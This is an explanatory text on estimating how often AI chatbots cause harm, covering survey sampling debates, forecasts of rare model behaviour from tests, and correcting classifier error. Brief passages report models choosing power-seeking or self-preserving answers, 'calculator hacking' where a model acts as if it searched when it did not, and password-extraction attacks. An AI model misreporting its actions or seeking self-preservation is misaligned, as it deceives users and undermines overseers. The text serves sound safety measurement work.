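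Suppose reviewers read only the 2,000 flagged conversations that users complained about and find that 400 of them, or 20%, are harmful. The other 18,000 flagged conversations contain 600 harmful ones, a rate of 3.3%, so the true total is 1,000. Applying the 20% rate to all 20,000 gives an estimate of 4,000. The estimate is too high because harm makes users more likely to complain, so a flagged conversation that drew a complaint is more likely to be harmful than one with the same x that did not.

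A sample can be lopsided in other ways without causing this problem. If reviewers choose long conversations more often than short ones, and harm is more common in long ones, the analyst can include length in the model and predict harm separately for each length. This works as long as harm did not affect which conversations reviewers chose among those of the same length.

When harm itself affects which cases are selected, valid estimates require a description of that effect. Chambers considers such a description typically impossible, or at least very difficult, to produce, though analysts who depend on data that users volunteer have to attempt it by modelling who volunteers. He notes that proponents of the model-based approach therefore usually favour some form of random selection too. It guarantees that selection is unrelated to harm given x, although they don't need it to calculate a standard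 error.

### Estimates for small groups

Models are most useful where a sample contains too few cases for a direct estimate. According to the review *Sample survey theory and methods*, models are increasingly used for small groups because governments want figures for small areas and the direct estimates for those areas often have large standard errors. The US Census Bureau was already using models for this purpose in 1947.

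A regulator might want to know how often the invented chatbot's flagged conversations are harmful in one language. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 flagged conversations and find that 5% are harmful. Only 40 are in Portuguese, and six of those, or 15%, are harmful. If the true rate in Portuguese were 5%, an estimate from 40 conversations would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so the 15% may be partly luck.

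A multilevel model gives each language its own rate but treats these rates as scattered around a common average. The estimate for a language is then a compromise:

estimate = w × the language's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = V ÷ (V + S)

V is the variance of the true rates between languages, and S is the sampling variance of the language's own rate. A language with few readings has a large S and therefore a small w, so its estimate stays close to the average. In 1979, Fay and Herriot published an influential model of this type that replaces the average with a prediction from known characteristics of each area.

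If true rates differ between languages with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the weight w on the rate found in the Portuguese sample is 0.25, and the estimate for Portuguese is 7.5%. If reviewers had found the same 15% in 1,000 Portuguese conversations, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 13.9%. For languages with 40 reviewed conversations, the model reduces the typical error from 3.4 points to 1.7, provided the true rates vary as it assumes.

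The model improves estimates on average across languages, but it can make the estimate for an individual language worse. If the chatbot really fails in 15% of flagged Portuguese conversations, the model's estimate from a sample of 40 will average about 7.5%. The model most strongly understates the rates of the languages where failures are most common, which a regulator may most want to find. One partial safeguard is to adjust the group estimates so that they add up to the direct estimate for the whole population. The model then affects only how the harm is divided among the groups.

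Poststratification, or reweighting to known group sizes, corrects a sample whose composition differs from the population's. Suppose the service's operator knows that minors hold 100,000 of its million conversations, but they account for 4,000 of the 10,000 its reviewers read.

| | Conversations | Read | Harmful among those read | Rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 4,000 | 22 | 0.55% | 550 |
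| Adults | 900,000 | 6,000 | 6 | 0.10% | 900 |
| Sum | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 28 | | 1,450 |

Multiplying the raw rate of 0.28% by a million would have given 2,800. The reweighted total is right if, within each age group, minors and adults, the conversations reviewers read resemble the ones they did not. Dividing the population into smaller groups makes this assumption more plausible but leaves fewer readings in each. Twenty languages, six age bands and five topics make 600 groups, with an average of 17 readings each.

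Multilevel regression and poststratification combines the two methods. The analyst fits a multilevel model to estimate the rate in all 600 groups, multiplies each rate by the known size of its group and adds up the results. Valliant cites a 2015 paper by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman for a Bayesian version. The method needs the size of every combination of language, age and topic, and a chatbot company may have to estimate some of these characteristics too. The method also cannot correct for a cause of harm that is missing from the model and affects who enters the sample.

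### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Developers face a larger prediction problem before they release a model, because they can test it on thousands of queries but users may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to predict behaviour that never occurs during the tests.

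A language model generates text partly at random, so a query that usually leads to a refusal may occasionally lead to a dangerous answer. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can learn little about this chance from a single harmless response, because two queries that both produced refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. They can estimate the chance by generating many responses, or calculate the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model.

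The method predicts how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For the Gumbel shape, which the researchers assume here, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

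log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. On this line, the logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
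|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably produce no successes, yet the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed about 10% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the value in the second row were 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 10% to about 1%.

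The researchers forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when every query gets one response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability of eliciting a harmful response, that chance is 63%. None of the three quantities is a total in the sense of the chatbot example. The expected number of harmful responses is the sum of all the elicitation probabilities, so it depends on the ordinary queries as well as the worst ones.

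For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues took test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast four models' worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Because the probabilities were tiny, the average difference between forecast and actual risk was less than 0.02.

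The straight line did better than a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the bell curve. For behaviour frequency the gap was larger, with average errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude against 3.3 or more. In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05 for the straight line and 0.12 for the bell curve.

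These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, at least six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000. They could not check this because generating that many queries would have been too expensive. Predictions at that scale depend on the line staying straight.

### When users' queries differ from the test queries

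Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. They recommend building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how the forecast can fail. The line may bend beyond the last test score, making the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment, even when both sets of queries come from the same source, and the forecast will then tend to be too low. If one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

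They tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. The behaviour they forecast was beginning a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which were openly available and varied widely in size. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Only about a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts had been too low. One language model following one instruction wrote all their queries for each substance, and real prompts are probably more varied, which may explain part of the difference.

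Forecasts become less accurate still when the two sources genuinely differ. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that such a difference can cause an arbitrarily large error if the deployment is large enough, even when the two sources are almost identical by standard measures. Suppose one real query in a million is of a kind missing from the tests, and half of these queries elicit the behaviour. A billion queries would then produce about 500 cases that the tests gave no reason to expect.

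Their remedy is to retrain the model until its highest scores follow a straight line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The training needs a large collection of queries that includes the rare kinds, and they tested it only on new prompts of the kinds used in training.

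*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which oversamples harmful responses, to estimate the risk from a single query without extrapolating. Schwarzer and Niekum alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe one. This is the same correction as dividing by the inclusion probability, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. But the result applies only to the given query, and estimating a total also requires knowing which queries users send. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous in itself.

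In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the prompts after three stages show the target behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They measured how often prompts lead to extremely long responses in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to repetitive responses in ten of them. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, made by turning random numbers into strings of words, and changing the distribution changes the probability considerably. Eshra and colleagues say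 that their figures allow comparisons between models and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real conversations with an earlier model to forecast how often a new one would misbehave. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. A language model then judged whether the response showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad responses served as the forecast, on the assumption that the new model's users would write much the same things. The researchers later compared their forecasts with what happened.

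Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that the same procedure measured after release. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its predictions before looking at the results, although it had updated its procedure after the model's release. One forecast badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

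The simulations did not clearly beat the simplest model, which assumes that rates stay the same from one release to the next. They gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were more useful where rates changed, giving the better forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in what users wrote. They compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from its own users with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. These changes alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations, which came from a different setting in 2023 and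 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

These results concern behaviours common enough to appear in a simulation. For rarer ones, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in a stratified sample. They warn that this would still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things that users had no reason to ask of the old one.

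## Is extrapolation measurement or assumption?

Suppose the company draws 10,000 of its million conversations at random and its reviewers find 14 harmful ones. Design-based estimation gives each sampled conversation a weight of 100, for an estimated total of 1,400 harmful conversations. A model-based analyst could assume that every conversation had the same chance of being harmful and predict 1,386 harmful ones among the 990,000 unread. Adding the 14 gives 1,400 again, and the standard errors also agree. Gregoire applies the labels "design-based" and "model-based" to the inference rather than the estimator, because either the random draw or a model can justify the same formula.

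The figure of 1,400 is a measurement with a known margin of error if the random draw supports it. If the model is its only support, the figure is no more reliable than the assumption that the unread conversations resemble the read ones.

### How random sampling became the standard

Anders Kiaer, the first director of Statistics Norway, presented his sample surveys to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Most of his colleagues believed that only a complete census could give useful information. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) describes how long they took to accept sampling. Kiaer chose his samples to reflect the country in miniature. Lucien March suggested in 1903 that random selection could give such surveys an objective basis, and Arthur Bowley developed the theory in 1906. In 1925 the institute accepted sampling but let investigators decide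 whether to choose samples randomly or deliberately.

Neyman's 1934 paper against purposive selection gradually settled that choice. W. Edwards Deming heard Neyman speak in London in 1936 and arranged for him to lecture to US government statisticians. For the 1940 US census, Deming, Morris Hansen and others designed a sample of one in twenty people to answer additional questions. Hansen's 1953 textbook with William Hurwitz and William Madow became a standard work, and Brewer doubts that its two volumes contain the word "model". When Brewer visited the Census Bureau in 1966 and tried to bring up models, Hansen told him "We don't need models" and changed the subject. Valliant, who worked for Hansen in the 1970s, says Hansen's biggest fear was that models would lead people to give up probability sampling.

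Royall's 1970 paper ended the consensus, and statisticians quickly took sides. Brewer thinks the argument became more heated because the two sides used words such as "variance" in different senses, so a correct statement by one side could sound like nonsense to the other.

### The case for relying on the random draw

In the design-based argument, the investigator sets each unit's chance of selection, so these chances are known without any assumptions about the population. The estimator is therefore right on average and, in large samples, has a known margin of error, whatever the unread conversations contain.

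Rao (2011) explains in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* that government agencies favour this approach because it does not depend on models. He cites the statistician T.M.F. Smith, who called it "procedural inference" and considered it the right approach for surveys in the public domain. People who disagree about how often a chatbot causes harm can still agree on how the company drew its sample.

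The argument fails if something other than the investigator's procedure affects which units enter the sample. Suppose the company draws 10,000 conversations, but users delete 1,000 of them before reviewers read them. The reviewers find 13 harmful conversations among the other 9,000. The estimated total is 1,300 if all the deleted conversations were harmless and 101,300 if all were harmful. If they were harmful as often as the rest, the estimate is 1,444, but users may be more likely to delete conversations that went badly.

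Rao accepts that all survey statisticians need models to handle refusals, missing records and measurement errors. They can model either the missing values or which values go missing. Some methods do both and give a valid result if either model is correct. A design-based survey with missing records therefore also rests partly on assumptions, though the random draw limits how much of the estimate depends on them.

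### Samples that nobody drew

Another objection applies even to a perfectly drawn sample. Suppose the company tosses a coin to decide whether to read 100 conversations or 10,000. The standard error is about 3,800 with the small sample and 380 with the large one. Averaging the variance over both outcomes gives a standard error of 2,700. Once reviewers have read 10,000 conversations, reporting 2,700 would be absurd, because the possibility of a smaller sample no longer affects the error.

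Valliant gives the general rule behind this example, the conditionality principle. Under it, an analyst should treat as fixed any observed outcome whose probabilities are fully known and do not depend on the quantity of interest. The coin toss meets these conditions, and so does the random selection of units, because the investigator chose all its probabilities. Followed strictly, the principle therefore rules out averaging over possible samples, which design-based estimation relies on.

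Some random samples are visibly unrepresentative. Suppose hospitals discharge patients roughly in proportion to their beds, and the hospitals in a random sample average 10% more beds than all hospitals do. Multiplying the average number of discharges in the sample by the total number of hospitals will then overestimate total discharges by about 10%. The estimator is unbiased because such errors cancel out over all possible samples, but the analyst has only one sample and can see that its hospitals are larger than average. Royall calls the design-based definition of bias misleading for this reason. A larger sample is usually more representative, but the error from this imbalance shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so confidence intervals do not become more reliable.

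*Conditional Coverage Properties of Finite Population Confidence Intervals*, a 1985 paper by Royall and William Cumberland, tested this on six populations. They drew 10,000 simple random samples of 32 units from each population and calculated 95% intervals with several methods. How often the intervals missed the true total depended on the average size of the units in the sample. The results did not favour models in general, because intervals that used the variance estimators of standard regression theory were "hopelessly unreliable".

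Design-based statisticians can correct for a lopsided sample if they know which characteristic is out of balance. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations should contain about 200 flagged ones. If it contains 228, the usual estimate will average about 1,590 instead of 1,450. Poststratification removes this excess by weighting the flagged and unflagged conversations to match their known numbers in the population. Rao describes a more general version, in which the analyst calculates error rates only over samples that resemble the one drawn. This answers much of the objection in large samples, but someone still has to decide in which ways the samples must be alike.

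### The case for relying on a model

Royall denies that the random draw provides any information about the unread conversations, which are the only ones still uncertain after the review. The statistician V.P. Godambe had given a mathematical reason for this in 1966, based on the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis.

The 990,000 unread conversations could all be harmless or all be harmful, and either population would match what the reviewers found in the 10,000 they read. The random number generator ignored the content of the conversations, so it was equally likely to pick these 10,000 in either case. Every population that matches the readings therefore has the same likelihood. Judged by likelihood, the data give no reason to prefer any of them, so preferring one requires an assumption about how the unread conversations relate to the read ones.

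The likelihood changes if the analyst keeps only the count, 14 in 10,000, and ignores which conversations the reviewers read. If all the unread conversations were harmful, a random draw would almost never have included so few harmful ones. Design-based statisticians can attribute this to random selection. But an analyst who ignores which conversations were read is treating them all as interchangeable, and defenders of models can reply that this is also an assumption about the population. That assumption is much weaker than a model of harm, though it is unsuitable when the analyst knows something relevant about particular conversations, such as whether they were flagged.

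Bowley had raised a similar difficulty in 1934, when he gave the vote of thanks for Neyman's paper and wondered whether a confidence interval was "a confidence trick". He wanted to know the chance that the true proportion lay within the stated limits, but from the theory he could conclude only that it did or that something improbable had happened. Neyman replied that Bowley's question could not be answered without first assigning probabilities to the possible values. The long-run error rate that Neyman offered is useful to a regulator who receives such intervals every week, but less useful to someone who has to act on one interval and can see that the sample behind it is unusual.

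Royall mainly argues against what he calls the Randomization Principle, the view that only deliberate randomization can supply the probabilities for statistical inference. He quotes the statistician Alan Stuart, who wrote in 1962 that without random sampling "the whole apparatus of inference from sample to population falls to the ground". Royall objects that this principle would also rule out valid inference from observational studies, although statisticians in other fields draw such inferences all the time. He still values random selection as protection against unconscious bias. According to Valliant, R.A. Fisher had argued similarly in the discussion of Neyman's paper that randomization was good for designing a study but not for analysing its results.

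Common practice in other fields shows that statisticians can make inferences without random selection, but it does not show that those inferences are as reliable as those from random samples. An observational study can be badly wrong if its model is wrong.

### Basu's elephants

The best-known attack on design-based estimation is a story from Basu's *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling* (1971). A circus owner needs the total weight of his 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. He chooses Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago and, according to the trainer, still is. He plans to multiply Sambo's weight by 50.

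The circus statistician objects that this plan cannot give an unbiased estimate. He and the owner agree on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99/100 chance of being picked and the other 49 elephants share the remaining 1/100, or 1/4900 each according to *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011). The draw picks Sambo, and the owner is happy until the statistician insists on the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides Sambo's weight by 99/100. The statistician loses his job over this estimator, which would have multiplied the big elephant Jumbo's weight by 4,900 if Jumbo had been picked.

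Suppose Sambo weighs 3 tonnes, Jumbo weighs 5, and the whole herd weighs 150.

| Elephant drawn | Chance | Weight in tonnes | Estimated total in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sambo | 99/100 | 3 | 3.03 |
| Jumbo | 1/4900 | 5 | 24,500 |
| Another elephant of average weight | 1/4900 | 3 | 14,700 |

The estimator is unbiased. Sambo contributes 0.99 × 3.03, or 3 tonnes, to the average estimate. Each of the others contributes its own weight, because drawing it gives an estimate of 4,900 times its weight and happens on average once in 4,900 draws. Together they add 147 tonnes. The average estimate is exactly 150 tonnes, but no single draw gives an estimate close to that.

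The story shows that an unbiased estimator can still be a bad one, and that knowing the selection probabilities does not settle which estimator to use. In *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (2022), Roderick Little argues that the performance of design-based estimators depends on implicit models, and he calls the elephants an extreme and satirical example. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works well when the values are roughly proportional to the selection probabilities. Here that would require Sambo to weigh 4,851 times as much as each of the other elephants.

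But the mathematics of the design-based approach is still valid, and the statistician could have used it to foresee the problem. Even if all 50 elephants weighed 3 tonnes, the variance formula would give a standard error of about 1,460 tonnes, nearly ten times the total. A sensible design avoids this. If every elephant had a 1/50 chance of selection, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would be 50 times the weight of the selected elephant, which is the owner's formula. If the chances were proportional to the weights from three years ago and every elephant had since grown by the same percentage, any draw would give exactly the right total.

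Most design-based statisticians don't insist on unbiasedness either. Rao quotes Hansen, Madow and Tepping's warning that insisting on it often makes the error much larger than necessary. For large samples, they require design consistency, which means roughly that the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows. One alternative, the Hájek estimator, divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights and multiplies the result by the population size. With a sample of one elephant, the sampling weights cancel, so the estimate is 50 times that elephant's weight, whichever one is drawn. Drawing Jumbo would still give an estimate as high as 250 tonnes, but not 24,500.

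The owner's method also has a weakness, because it relies on the trainer's word that Sambo is average. If Sambo has been ill and now weighs 10% less than the average elephant, the estimate will be 10% too low, and weighing Sambo cannot reveal the error. The trainer's word may well be good enough for loading elephants.

### The 1983 critique

In their 1983 reply to Royall, Hansen, Madow and Tepping simulated sampling from an artificial population that departed from the ratio model too slightly for most checks to detect. They divided the population into strata and drew a random sample from each, allocating the sample among strata almost optimally, as business surveys commonly do when a few units are very large. Every sampled unit responded, and selection did not depend on the values they wanted to estimate, so neither nonresponse nor biased selection could explain a failure.

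With samples of 100 units, the model's 95% intervals contained the true average only about 70% of the time, according to Rao. Model-assisted intervals, which use a model but rely on random selection for their validity, contained it 94.4% of the time.

A fairly small bias can reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 70%. If the estimates follow a bell curve and the standard error is correct, a bias of 1.4 standard errors is enough. A larger sample lowers coverage further, because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias. With four times as many units and the same bias, only about 18% of the intervals would contain the true value.

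The chatbot company could easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose it assumes that unflagged conversations are harmless and tests the assumption by reading a random sample of 1,000. If 450 unflagged conversations are actually harmful, there is still a 63% chance that the reviewers find none of them and the assumption seems to hold.

Brewer's account includes the obvious objection that the distortion would not have occurred in a balanced sample of the kind Royall had recommended since 1973. Hansen, Madow and Tepping's sample was unbalanced because their allocation favoured large units.

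An investigator can balance a sample only on known characteristics, and the sample may still differ from the population on others, as Gini and Galvani's did. Random selection tends to balance unknown characteristics too, though any single sample may still be unbalanced. The cube method, which Deville and Tillé published in 2004, combines the two approaches by selecting at random among samples that are balanced or nearly balanced.

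In 1983, Little proposed a different answer, which was to use only models that fit the sample and lead to design-consistent estimates. In Hansen, Madow and Tepping's example, a model that gives each stratum its own average meets this condition. For the chatbot, such a model would estimate separate rates of harm for flagged and unflagged conversations. Rao accepts that this solves the example but doubts that it works in general. Surveys with many small strata often use the combined ratio estimator, which applies one ratio across all of them, and Rao knows of no suitable model that would lead to it.

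Both replies protect the model-based estimate by making it agree with a design-based one. In a balanced sample, the ratio estimator gives the same total as multiplying the sample average by the population size. With a separate average for each stratum, the model gives the ordinary stratified estimate. The critique therefore showed that passing the usual checks is not enough to make a model safe to rely on, but not that models must fail.

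### Combining the two approaches

Meeden (2011), in *Discussion of "Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice"*, repeats the observation that each side in such disputes compares an ideal version of its own method with the other method as it is actually practiced. A perfectly executed random sample will beat a careless model, but a correct model will beat a random sample with many missing records. Meeden believes the two approaches are often more alike in practice than people suppose, and several statisticians have tried to combine them.

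Brewer would use both at once. He keeps Royall's prediction formula but changes how it calculates the slope b, the expected value per unit of size:

b = Σ (1/πᵢ − 1) yᵢ ÷ Σ (1/πᵢ − 1) xᵢ, over the sampled units

A unit with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents itself and nine unsampled units, so it gets a weight of nine. The resulting estimate of the total is nearly unbiased over repeated samples even when the model is wrong.

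For example, suppose the company reads 1,719 flagged conversations and finds 86 harmful ones, then reads 8,281 unflagged conversations and finds four. An analyst who sticks to the ratio model despite those four would divide 90 by 1,719, get a slope of 5.2% and estimate a total of 1,047. Brewer's weights give a slope of 7.6% and a total of 1,474, close to the true 1,450. The 7.6% slope is too high for the flagged conversations alone because it also includes the harm in the unflagged ones. In this simple case, Brewer's total equals the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

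Brewer also explains that a model alone may be more accurate than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator in small samples. Unless the model is exactly right, the estimator becomes more accurate once the sample is large enough. Suppose the company can read only 1,000 conversations. With the best stratified sample, its typical error would be about 800. If it read only flagged conversations and assumed the rest were harmless, its typical error would be about 470, even though the assumption is false. The stratified sample becomes more accurate at about 3,100 conversations. The company could not calculate this threshold without knowing how many harmful conversations the classifier misses.

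Rao prefers design-based inference for large samples, with models used to improve the estimator but not to justify it. He considers models vital for small groups with few or no sampled units. He adds that relying on models in large official surveys is difficult in practice, because these surveys measure many things and statisticians would have to validate a model for each one.

Little wants every survey to be analyzed with a Bayesian model that also performs well over repeated samples, an approach called calibrated Bayesian inference. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values before seeing the data, and updates it with the sample. This produces a credible interval and the probability that the true value lies within it, which is what Bowley had asked for. To calibrate the method, the analyst chooses the model and the prior so that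 95% credible intervals also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The model therefore has to include the features of the sampling design, such as the strata and any clusters of conversations from the same user.

The advantage is clearest with rare harms. In the best stratified sample, reviewers can expect to find only about four harmful conversations among those that were not flagged. The usual 95% interval for the total number of such conversations contains the true value, 450, in only about 89% of samples. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every prevalence as equally plausible in advance, contains it in about 94%. Little also argues that design-based inference has no satisfactory method of its own for handling nonresponse or nonrandom samples. A Bayesian model can include these problems, but the answer then depends on assumptions that may be impossible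 to test with the sample.

Simulations have not settled whether design consistency is essential. Rao reviews experiments in which Zheng and Little's flexible models generally gave more accurate estimates than standard design-based methods, despite not being design-consistent. Zheng and Little did not compare these models with model-assisted estimators that used the same flexible curves. Breidt, Claeskens and Opsomer made that comparison for stratified samples and found that the model-assisted version was sometimes much better and never worse.

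Bayesian methods remain a minority position among survey statisticians. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023), which takes a Bayesian view, cites Little's remark that advocating these methods to them was like "swimming upstream".

### A test for published totals

A published total usually combines measurement and assumption. A reader can separate them by listing what must be true for the total to be right, then checking which of those conditions the sampling method ensured. The table applies this test to two estimates that the chatbot company might publish.

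| Statement | Random sample of the whole log | Random sample of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Within the margin of error, the read conversations represent the unread ones in the group sampled | True by sampling | True by sampling |
| Unflagged conversations are harmless | Not needed | Assumption |
| The log contains every conversation | Assumption | Assumption |
| Reviewers could read every conversation drawn | Company can check | Company can check |
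| Reviewers judged every conversation correctly | Assumption | Assumption |

An ordinary margin of error covers only the statement in the first row.

It also matters how much the total would change if an assumption were false. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations were harmful, the estimate from the flagged sample would be too low by 980. The company can sample the unflagged conversations instead of assuming they are harmless. If reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and found no harmful ones, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 980 harmful conversations among all the unflagged ones. That limit is high, but it depends on random sampling rather than on trust in the classifier.

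Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 12 million US chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025 depends much more on assumptions. It requires that OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users be right for ChatGPT. It also requires that the same percentage apply to US users, other companies' chatbots and every month of the year, and that each affected user have one such conversation a week. A random sample of ChatGPT's logs could support the percentage for ChatGPT in the period sampled, but would provide no evidence about users of other chatbots.

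## Counting with a classifier that makes mistakes

Estimating a total from a random sample requires labelling the sampled conversations correctly, and in most estimates of AI harm a language model does the labelling. Sampling ten times as many conversations cuts the sampling error to about a third, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. A classifier that flags 2% of harmless conversations will still flag 2% of them in the larger sample.

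### How wrong labels change a total

A classifier flags some of the harmful units, at a rate equal to its recall, and some of the harmless ones, at its false positive rate. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

In the invented service, the classifier flags 1,000 of the 1,450 harmful conversations, so its recall is 69%. It also flags 19,000 of the 998,550 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.9%. The correct and false flags are 0.1% and 1.9% of all conversations, so the measured prevalence is 2%, compared with a true prevalence of 0.145%.

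False positives matter most when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate what happens at Pinterest if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. With a recall of 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are false. Low recall distorts the estimate less. If the model caught only 50% of violations, the measured prevalence would be 0.15%, still above the true 0.1%. Missed cases can lower the estimate by at most the true prevalence, but false positives can raise it to many times that figure. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions mainly to keep false positives down. OpenAI's warning about measuring rare conversations rests on the same arithmetic.

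The two kinds of mistake cancel out when

true prevalence = false positive rate ÷ (1 − recall + false positive rate)

If a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false positives and missed cases cancel out when the prevalence of the harm is about 1%. The same classifier would overcount a rarer harm and undercount a more common one.

Mistakes also accumulate when an analyst counts larger units, such as users instead of conversations. Suppose the company counts a user as affected if the classifier flags any of that user's conversations. A user with 20 harmless conversations then has about a 32% chance of being counted, if the false positives are independent. The number of affected users could therefore be badly wrong even if the classifier rarely misjudged individual conversations.

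### Inverting the formula

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the invented service, it gives (2% − 1.903%) ÷ (68.97% − 1.903%), or 0.145%, which is the true rate.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which the company has to estimate from a validation set of conversations that experts have also labelled. If the estimate were 1.8%, the corrected total would be about 2,980. At 2.0% it would be zero, and at 2.1% it would be about −1,500.

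If the company runs the classifier on the whole log and estimates both error rates from experts' labels on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the corrected total has a standard error of about 2,050. That is more than five times the standard error of 380 from ignoring the classifier and scaling up the experts' labels. Most of the error comes from estimating the false positive rate. Reducing the error from that source alone to 380 would take expert labels for about 290,000 harmless conversations.

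Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards for a similar reason. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. For the invented classifier, the false positive rate is 95% of the measured prevalence, so the correction is necessary but very imprecise.

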